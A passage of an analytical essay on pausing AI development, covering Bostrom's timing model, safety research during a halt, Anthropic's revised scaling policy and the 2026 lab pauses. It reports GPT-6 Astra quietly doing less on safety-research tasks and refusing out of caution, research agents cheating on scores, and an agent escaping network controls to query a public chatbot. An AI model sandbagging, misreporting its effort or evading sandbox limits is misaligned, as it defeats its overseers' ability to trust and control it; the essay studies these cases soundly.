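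In the scenario where the system already exists, this policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1%, 4.9 years if it is 50%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Even the safest system is delayed, because nobody knows at first that it is safe. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, with faster research in the middle years, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk at launch, but the overall outcome is better.

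These gains are small partly because Bostrom assumed infrequent and rather weak tests. But in his model, a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test. Anthropic warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very late, and in that case this would not be true.

### Counting future generations

Most of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns whose interests it counts. Jan Kulveit objected in the comments under it that even people now alive want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They may want their children to be happy, the world to survive, or the world they live in to make sense to them. The forum user habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the whole human future on a faint hope of immortality. He also complained that the paper often states its conclusions without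 repeating that they hold only if future people do not count.

Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out one part of ethics at a time. He said that concern for children favors a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favors an earlier one. Another commenter defended the paper's focus, citing falling birth rates and spending habits as evidence that most people care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants.

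Even a modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. The reader who found the misprint also reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. At a starting risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. The wait was at least four years at every combination of risk and speed in the paper's basic table.

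Someone who cares about humanity's whole future can use the same stopping rule, but replace the death rate with the yearly chance, *h*, that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before the launch. If a successful launch removes that danger, the cutoff becomes *h*/(*h* + *k*). *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) also weighs the risk from AI against the risk of other catastrophes, and the stopping condition that Bostrom attributes to Binder amounts to this formula. The next table uses an invented *h* of 0.1% a year and again starts from a risk of 50%.

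| *k* | Wait if only people now alive count | Cutoff if the whole future counts | Wait if the whole future counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 9% | 170 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 1% | 39 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 0.1% | 6 years |

Slow safety research is a reason to launch at once if only people now alive count, but a reason for the longest wait if future generations count too, because civilisation can outlast a delay that no one now alive would survive. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered existential risk.

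The result depends heavily on *h*. If other dangers add up to 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the 39-year wait shrinks to 17 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the general point that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it if not. So the level of AI risk helps decide how long to wait, but only in comparison with the other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A few percent is far below the risks at which Bostrom's decision-maker would often launch, but it is not close to zero.

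Another reader raised outcomes worse than death. If a few powerful people made superintelligence serve only them, everyone else might end up in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model leaves this possibility out, because in it a successful launch gives everyone a long and usually better life. Including it would lengthen the wait only if the extra time made such an outcome less likely.

### Wealth instead of lifespan

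The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in 2024. In his simplest model, a government decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best time to stop is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 30% growth and a 1% risk, the government would run the AI until people value a year of life at 30 times what they consume in a year. People in the United States today value it at about six times their yearly consumption.

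People value a year of life more highly as they get richer, because another year becomes more attractive while another dollar adds less. How quickly this happens greatly affects how long they should run the AI. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they should run it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to wellbeing, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a total risk of 33%. If wellbeing instead levels off towards a ceiling, they may reach it after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never switch the AI on in either case, because a year of life is already worth more than the five years' consumption at which they would stop.

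Jones is more cautious than Bostrom when AI only makes people richer, because even a large gain in wealth may add little to an already comfortable life. He accepts much more risk when AI also lowers death rates, since the lives saved directly offset the lives put at risk.

Jones's model has no safety research, but a later extension adds it. In the extension, AI brings 30% growth at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, and that risk falls while the AI is paused. A six-month pause is assumed to cut the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra wealth keeps adding a fair amount to wellbeing, and even then only if the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. The best pause raises the value of the future by about 3%, while the harmful ones lower it by about 0.4%.

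The extension also looked for the best length of pause. At first it found that most settings justified no pause, and the rest justified one of 5 or 13 years. In August 2025 its author reported that the code behind the table of best pauses had found a local optimum instead of the global one. With the corrected code, a pause was also best in further cases, so the original table had understated the case for pausing.

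### Control over the launch and knowledge of the rate

In all these models, one decision-maker chooses the date. Bostrom accepts that nobody has that control, and he lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, but points out that such a lead is now a few months at most. In the scenario with the burst of progress, a wait of 3.6 months would cut a 50% risk to about 35%, but a wait of nine years would require rivals to wait as well.

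Developers may also disagree about when to stop waiting. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. At a *k* of 0.1, a developer who cares only about people now alive would launch at a risk of 19%, while one who cares about the whole future would wait until the risk fell to 1%. A technique that helps the first developer reach 19% sooner could lead it to launch before the second can reach 1%.

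The models also assume that the speed of safety research is known in advance. Suppose the risk is 50%, only people now alive count, and nobody knows whether research is fast (*k* = 0.1) or slow (*k* = 0.01). By Bostrom's formula for remaining life, waiting 9.5 years instead of launching now gains about 200 years of life expectancy if research is fast and loses about 90 if it is slow. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of fast research is above about 31%.

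The decision-maker does not have to commit to the whole wait at the start. A one-year delay loses only about nine and a half years out of an expected 700 if research is slow, and gains more than 50 years if research is fast. Waiting a year and then reassessing would make sense if researchers can measure how fast the risk is falling.

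## Would safety research make progress during a halt?

Bostrom's model takes the speed of safety research as given, but a halt might change it. If researchers can only learn to make powerful AI safe by working on it, a halt slows them down too, and the risk may be almost as high when the halt ends as when it began.

### The argument that research needs new models

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this argument in a 2023 essay for an online debate about pausing AI. Belrose noted that people almost never get a complex system right at the first attempt. They watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would break this loop, because researchers could try their ideas only on OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, and on weaker models. Belrose thought developers could already align these models fairly well.

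Belrose also argued that safety researchers had in effect already lived through a pause, because before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. In that period they worked on theory, argued about philosophy on internet forums and ran small experiments with toy systems. Belrose thought this achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. MIRI led the theoretical work and, by Belrose's account, has since admitted that it failed. The progress that impressed Belrose came later, from methods researchers tried on large language models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many of these methods also made the models more useful, which suggested to Belrose that safety can hardly advance while capabilities stand still.

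The years before GPT-3 are a poor guide to a halt that starts now, because safety researchers had no general-purpose models then and would keep every existing model during a halt. Belrose's view that researchers had little left to learn from GPT-4 depends on a narrow definition of alignment, in which a model is aligned if it tries to do what its user wants. Belrose counts users tricking a model into giving harmful answers as a separate problem, and researchers who also wanted to solve that problem had plenty to do on GPT-4.

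### What existing models can still teach

A halt could still allow researchers to study, run and retrain existing models. How much research could continue would depend on the rules. A limit on the size of training runs would allow most experiments, while a ban on all training would end many of them. In one forum debate, a supporter of Plan A objected to MIRI's proposed treaty partly because they expected it to substantially slow safety research on current kinds of model.

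There is good evidence that researchers can still learn a lot from old models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and, once a monitor had approved the code, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could not simply train the small model to copy a stronger one, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general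 abilities.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. That model was tiny for 2026, with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and sycophancy is a well-known fault.

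It is less clear that fixing small models teaches anyone how to align a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no tests yet, because they are new in the most advanced models or seemed too minor to measure in weaker ones. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. This is a more careful version of Belrose's point. It suggests that research during a halt would go well at first, then slow down as researchers ran out of faults they could study in today's models.

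Some researchers think the hardest questions are conceptual. In their view, nobody yet has the concepts needed to understand what it means for a mind to have values, and developing them does not require new models. Others reply that people have worked on the theory for decades, so a few more years would probably achieve little.

### AI models as safety researchers

Safety researchers before 2020 also had no AI that could do research for them. To see how much that matters, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas about seven of the ten faults. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

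The contest favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning score was the best of about 150, so luck inflated it. In a second comparison without this problem, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150.

Claude Opus 4.8 already exists, so this kind of research could continue during a halt, at a speed that would depend mostly on money and chips. But a halt in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4 and no agents like these. Belrose was right that stronger models can speed up safety research. The case for a halt now depends on whether the next generation of models would speed up that research more than it would hasten the danger.

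Careful development relies on each generation of AI helping to align the next. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is encouraging, but the two models scored only 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, and a superintelligence might be much further ahead of the models helping to align it.

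Unlike all of this work, much safety research has no score to aim at, so somebody has to judge which ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do that. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another human expert.

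Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. But it gives little sign that more generally capable models are better at judging safety research. One reader also doubted that the people or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

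During a halt, the measurable part of safety research would probably still move quickly, and the rest would move at roughly human speed. On the evidence so far, continuing to build stronger models might not speed up the rest either. Humans also find this part hard. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on only about 53% of comparisons before they talked to each other.

A newer model can even be a worse assistant for safety research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did less work on coding tasks that looked like safety research, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家. OpenAI's researchers made pairs of tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like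 research on making AI more capable. It often gave no sign that it was doing less. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. The gap shrank to just 0.75 points once the researchers excluded every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt. They found no evidence of a plan to obstruct safety research, though they could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. The UK AI Security Institute had looked for this kind of sabotage in four earlier models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed cases, but two of the models often refused to help.

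Both sides can cite the Astra result. Zvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who took it as a sign that developers do not understand their models and should back off. Zvi describes a safety project inside OpenAI that was stuck for days with Astra and moved quickly once staff switched to another model. During a halt, researchers could keep using the models that work. But Astra's underperformance was close to zero early in its reinforcement learning and grew as that training went on, so nobody could have discovered it without training Astra, and this is the kind of feedback Belrose feared losing.

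People who favor careful development often want to continue until they have the most powerful AI they can still confidently control, and then use it for safety research. Sceptics expect any AI that can do the hard parts of that research to be too dangerous to trust with them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of it was crude, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The agents made little effort to hide it, and a more capable agent that did try might be much harder to catch.

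### If the problem takes decades, or has no solution

Some people hold nearly the opposite of Belrose's view. They think that aligning a superintelligence is impossible, or will take decades whatever tools researchers have. This view supports a halt only if the halt is very long.

Suppose the research will take between 20 and 60 years, with every length in that range equally likely. A 40-year halt then gives a 50% chance of finishing in time, while a pause of two or even ten years gives none. If the problem has no solution, only a permanent halt keeps people safe.

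So a pessimist about alignment who also doubts that a halt could last has little reason to work for a short pause, unless it leads to something longer. Governments might, for instance, use the time to understand the danger and work out how to keep AI development stopped. Some supporters of a long halt also want to use it to make humans more intelligent before anyone tries again. A supporter of Plan A liked that idea in principle but worried that it would take decades, since agreements of this kind often broke down in war games the supporter had helped run.

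Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that safety research would need decades. If agents can do in hours what takes people months, research that would take humans 40 years might take much less. But *TASTE* suggests that this speed does not yet extend to judging ideas that nobody can score, which most pessimists expect to be the hard part.

### Making developers shift their effort

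In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a way to get more safety research without a halt. Governments would require AI developers to devote at least a set share of their computing power to running models for outside safety organisations and doing safety research that they publish in full. Hubinger did not specify what that share should be.

The conditions are meant to stop developers from relabelling their ordinary research as safety research. A developer gains much less from research that its rivals can read, or from letting outsiders use its models. Hubinger also thinks the rule would be easy to enforce, because developers know exactly how they use their computing power, and so do many employees, who could report a breach. Hubinger concedes that a developer could still do poor safety research or pick weak outside partners, but it would at least have less computing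 power left for building stronger models.

One critic agreed that the rule was easier to get than a halt, but thought it so much less useful that even just calling for a global halt would be better. A defender of the proposal replied that no halt will bind everyone, so a halt only gains time, which somebody then has to use for safety research.

The defender suggested a way to compare the two. Let *x* be the number of years until dangerous AI arrives at the present pace, and *y* the number of years until researchers know how to make it safe. A policy multiplies the speed of AI progress by *c* and the speed of safety research by *s*. Safety comes first if

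*y*/*s* < *x*/*c*, or equivalently *s*/*c* > *y*/*x*.

The defender concluded that if safety is behind (*y* is larger than *x*), any policy must make *s* greater than *c*. He or she doubted that a global halt would do this, because those who broke it would care more about capabilities than safety. That condition is necessary but not sufficient. If dangerous AI is five years away and safety is 20 years away, *s* has to be more than four times *c*.

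The next table uses those two numbers. For Hubinger's rule, it also assumes that developers now use 5% of their computing power for safety and would have to use 30%. All these figures are invented.

| Policy | *c* | *s* | Dangerous AI arrives after | Safety is ready after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 1 | 1 | 5 years | 20 years |
| Hubinger's rule, progress proportional to computing power | 0.74 | 6 | 6.8 years | 3.3 years |
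| Hubinger's rule, progress proportional to its square root | 0.86 | 2.4 | 5.8 years | 8.2 years |
| Halt that stops 90% of AI progress and half of safety research | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 years | 40 years |
| Halt that stops 75% of AI progress and half of safety research | 0.25 | 0.5 | 20 years | 40 years |

A halt can therefore be worthwhile even if Belrose is right that it slows safety research, as long as it slows everything else much more. The 75% halt fails this test, but it would pass if safety research went even slightly faster than it does today, which might happen if developers used their idle chips for safety work. A government could also combine a halt with Hubinger's rule.

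The rule by itself works only if extra computing power makes safety research a lot faster. That is plausible for the kind of work Chen and colleagues automated, where agents can try hundreds of methods, but much less plausible for research that is stalled for lack of a good idea.

### Years of delay and the chance of success

These disagreements are about how the chance that alignment succeeds changes with years of delay. The table shows three possible curves, assuming for simplicity that alignment has no chance of succeeding without a delay.

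| View of the problem | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs up to 10 years of work, and existing models are enough | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but research stalls after a year without new models | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Needs 20 to 60 years of work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Someone who believes the first row should want a halt of several years. Someone who believes the second should want a halt of a year, followed by careful development. If the third row is right, any halt shorter than 20 years is wasted. Risk falls by a steady proportion each year in Bostrom's formula, so it cannot represent the third row. In that case, people who waited a year and then reassessed would also see no change in the chance of success and wrongly conclude that waiting was useless.

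A supporter of Plan A said this curve is what matters, and expected a substantial gain from having years or decades instead of no time. They said their group was trying to survey the people whose judgement on the curve they most respected, but the group does not appear to have published any results. Its version of the curve counts only the time that developers spend on precautions once AI is close to becoming dangerous. A year then may be worth more than a year now, as in Bostrom's scenario with a burst of progress.

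Eli Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* come closest to giving points on such a curve. If Plan A's ten-year delay explained its whole 47-point advantage over a race, each year would add 4.7 percentage points on average. The delay probably explains less, since Plan A also includes cooperation between governments. An average also doesn't show when the gain comes, so on these figures a two-year pause could achieve most of it or almost none.

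## What does one developer's halt achieve if the others continue?

A developer that stops alone removes the risk it would have added. Whether total risk falls depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic once promised to stop alone if necessary, but withdrew the promise in 2026, thinking that keeping it could make the world less safe.

### The promise and its withdrawal

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first policy of the kind that Karnofsky preferred to a campaign for a pause. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could build a more dangerous model before it had the matching safeguards, it would pause training or delay release.

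The promise always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. Under the second version, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards had passed a danger threshold or was about to.

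Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It moved more demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following these on its own. It also promised to publish safety goals and to report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them.

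Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others trained and released models with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

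Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests could not clearly show when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests could not prove that the risk was high. The US government had also shown little interest in safety, and some of the strongest security measures may be impossible without government help. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

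### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
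- **All the competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The July revision made the test of doubled progress harder to meet. Progress has to speed up overall, so AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not meet the test, however much research the AI does.

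Anthropic said it made the change because of a third situation, a close race against careless rivals. In such a race, the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to pause, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when the policy does not require it. If it continues mainly because rivals would create much of the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the decision.

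### Four developers

A hypothetical example shows when Anthropic's reasoning is right. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If one stops and the others change nothing, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. But if the other three respond by taking more risk, at 7% each, it rises to 19.6%, so the halt has made a catastrophe more likely. The halt no longer lowers the total risk once the other three reach 6.6% each.

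A halt by a careful developer is easier to cancel out than a halt by a reckless one.

| Risk from the developer that stops | Total if all four continue | Total if it stops and rivals stay at 5% | Rivals' risk at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.1% | 14.3% | 5.3% each |
| 5% | 18.5% | 14.3% | 6.6% each |
| 15% | 27.1% | 14.3% | 10% each |

Rivals might take more risk after one developer stops. They could hire its staff, win its customers and use the extra money to speed up. They could also lose access to its safety research. If that loss raised each rival's risk from 5% to 6%, the total would be 16.9%, so the halt would still help, but by much less. Yet the developer that stopped could put its idle staff and chips into safety research. If it published research that cut each rival's risk to 4%, the total would fall to 11.5%. The rivals might also become more careful because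 they had one fewer competitor close behind them.

The example may overstate the benefit of stopping, because it treats the four risks as independent. If the developers use similar methods, they may all succeed or all fail. In the extreme case, where one unknown fact about AI decides the result for everyone, the total risk is 5% whether three or four developers continue.

Halting can look even worse if the first developer to reach superintelligence determines what happens to everyone, since only the winner's risk then counts. Suppose the four developers are equally likely to win, and one has a risk of 1% while the others each have 5%. The total risk is 4% if the careful developer stays in the race and 5% if it leaves, so its halt does harm even if its rivals change nothing. If its own risk were 15%, leaving would cut the total from 7.5% to 5%.

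Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if the race has one winner and Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Developers cannot all be safer than average, even if each believes that it is.

### An argument that every developer can use

Each of the four developers can argue that halting alone would raise the total risk from 18.5% to 19.6%, because its rivals would react badly. If all four reason this way, they all continue, although the risk would be zero if they all stopped.

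The argument also holds when the risk is higher. If each of the four developers had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 93.8%. If one stopped and the risk from each of the other three rose to 61%, the total would be 94.1%. The rivals' risk has to rise by only about a fifth to cancel the gain from one developer's halt, compared with about a third in the original example. So four developers that each cared only about reducing the total risk could all continue, knowing that a catastrophe was almost certain.

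In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi worries that the behavior of rivals will become a "basically universal excuse to go forward essentially no matter how risky it is". He also points out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if somebody else was passing a threshold without them, while the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to pass.

Williams and Freund fear that other companies will follow Anthropic and weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks in return. They also think that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should do more to get all developers regulated.

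Much of the anger is about trust. In an online exchange that Zvi quotes, Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic had committed to pausing were "very clear", and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, the forum user who criticised Bostrom's model, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. The policy always allowed for revision, but that does little to reassure people who supported Anthropic, or went to work there, because they believed it would stop.

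Some critics of the broken promise still think Anthropic was right to drop it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause, but thinks that stopping because of the policy would make it look as if Anthropic had been forced to stop by its own mistake and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the change by saying the company had misjudged how much the politics of 2026 would favor safety, and was looking for the firm promises that would now achieve the most. Habryka answered that a promise is not firm if the company is only trying out different ones. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding promises wisely.

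Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred that it openly withdraw the promise, because keeping the promise and using the exception would give it a reason to play down the danger from its own models. This is a fair defense of Anthropic's honesty, but it does not address the objection that its new reasoning permits any level of risk.

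#### What a halt might tell other people

The four-developer example leaves out the effect of a halt on people outside the race. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to deal with the collective problem. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptably high but releases the model anyway.

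Even a small chance of such an effect could change the result. Suppose one developer's halt raises the total risk from 18.5% to 19.6% unless it persuades the other three to stop as well, in which case the risk falls to zero. By the break-even formula, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of persuading them is above about 5%. A company that depends on investors and customers might still refuse to stop, but it could not say that stopping would obviously make the world less safe.

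Anthropic's remaining promises require it to delay when it is well ahead, but let it stop delaying once its lead is gone. This opens them to a different criticism, that a promise which binds only when it is easy to keep is no promise at all. However, a halt is also more effective when the developer is ahead, because no rival is ready to take its place. That lead may be short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

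### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. These were short, partial pauses, but they give some evidence about what a developer loses by stopping alone.

OpenAI acted first, after two events described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and early tests suggested that its unreleased Astra model might be critically dangerous as a hacking tool. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced this on 18 August, but smaller runs continued.

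OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the tighter security. The new monitoring also requires continuing computing power, equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run, whereas the two-week pause was a single delay. The pause did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. By 11 September it had launched Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

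Anthropic did not join in. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. There is also no clear sign that it sped up. Companies rarely publish their training schedules, and these two were already moving fast, so a modest reaction would be hard to see.

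The August work did not solve the problem. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task. The August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity, but they stopped this run about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

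OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. It abandoned the model involved and resumed reinforcement learning on the others on 1 October. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI also searched its research systems for other ways out and found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's leaders acknowledged in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, that the September pause had hurt the company's competitive position.

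A pause like this differs from leaving the race because the developer comes back with better safeguards. Suppose a pause cuts one developer's risk from 5% to 4% in the four-developer example. If the rivals do not react, the total risk falls from 18.5% to 17.7%. This small benefit would disappear if each rival's risk rose to 5.3%. But rivals have less time to take advantage of a two-week pause than of a permanent halt, and a company that prevents a serious accident may also save money.

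In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and if two companies are three months apart, it is about half the gap. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports a further experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable.

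Anthropic's six-week delay counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. Zvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever gave up something important to pause for an extended period, though six weeks may be too short to count as extended. OpenAI's pauses may have made Anthropic's delay easier, or both companies may have become more worried about their own models.

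None of this shows what would happen if a company stopped for two years, when its rivals would have time to hire its staff, win its customers and change their plans. The companies also chose when to stop and restart, so they could avoid any pause that threatened their survival. The Next Web quotes Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom, who expected the length of OpenAI's effort to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check that a model is aligned.

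### Pledges to stop if others stop

A company that fears being overtaken can offer to stop if its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Both companies later called for a coordinated slowdown that would involve governments as well as AI companies.

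Such a pledge avoids the problem in the four-developer example, because no developer has to stop while the others speed up. But it requires almost nothing of a company until the others agree, so it is weak evidence that the company would really stop, and if every company waits for the rest, none of them will.

Insisting that everyone join also gives each developer a veto, even when a partial halt would help. The next table continues the example.

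| Developers that stop | Total risk if the rest stay at 5% each | Total risk if the rest go up to 7% each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Two | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Three | 5% | 7% |
| Four | 0% | 0% |

If all four developers continue, the total risk is 18.5%. If each remaining rival's risk rises to 7% in response to a halt, one developer stopping alone increases the total, but two stopping together reduce it by about five points. Each developer could therefore pledge to stop as soon as one other does, without waiting for all three. This would not work if the race has a single winner, because the outcome would still depend on the developers still in it.

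Each company would also need to know whether the others had kept their word. OpenAI's leaders say they make safety decisions without knowing what standards their rivals follow. Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for a delay apply. A rival could announce a halt and continue in secret, or stop training large models but keep improving its algorithms.

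A pledge among US companies alone would also leave out developers in China. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if every US company halted for longer than that, a Chinese developer could take the lead.

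## Does a race between states rule out a halt, however high the risk?

A long halt therefore has to bind at least the United States and China, and some people think their rivalry makes this impossible at any level of risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a state only months behind could stay behind for good, so the temptation to break out of a treaty would be too strong. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in 2026 that a state can build nuclear weapons and deter its rivals without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence amounts to using it. On this view, a state that stopped while its rival secretly succeeded would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that this kind of deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

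*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that quotes both of them, argues that they have the wrong game in mind. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and people use one of three of its games to describe the US-China rivalry.

### Three games

In the simplest version, each state either races or halts. In all three games, halting alone is the worst outcome for a state, so the games differ only in how the state ranks the other outcomes.

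| Game | Outcomes from best to worst for each state | What a halt would need |
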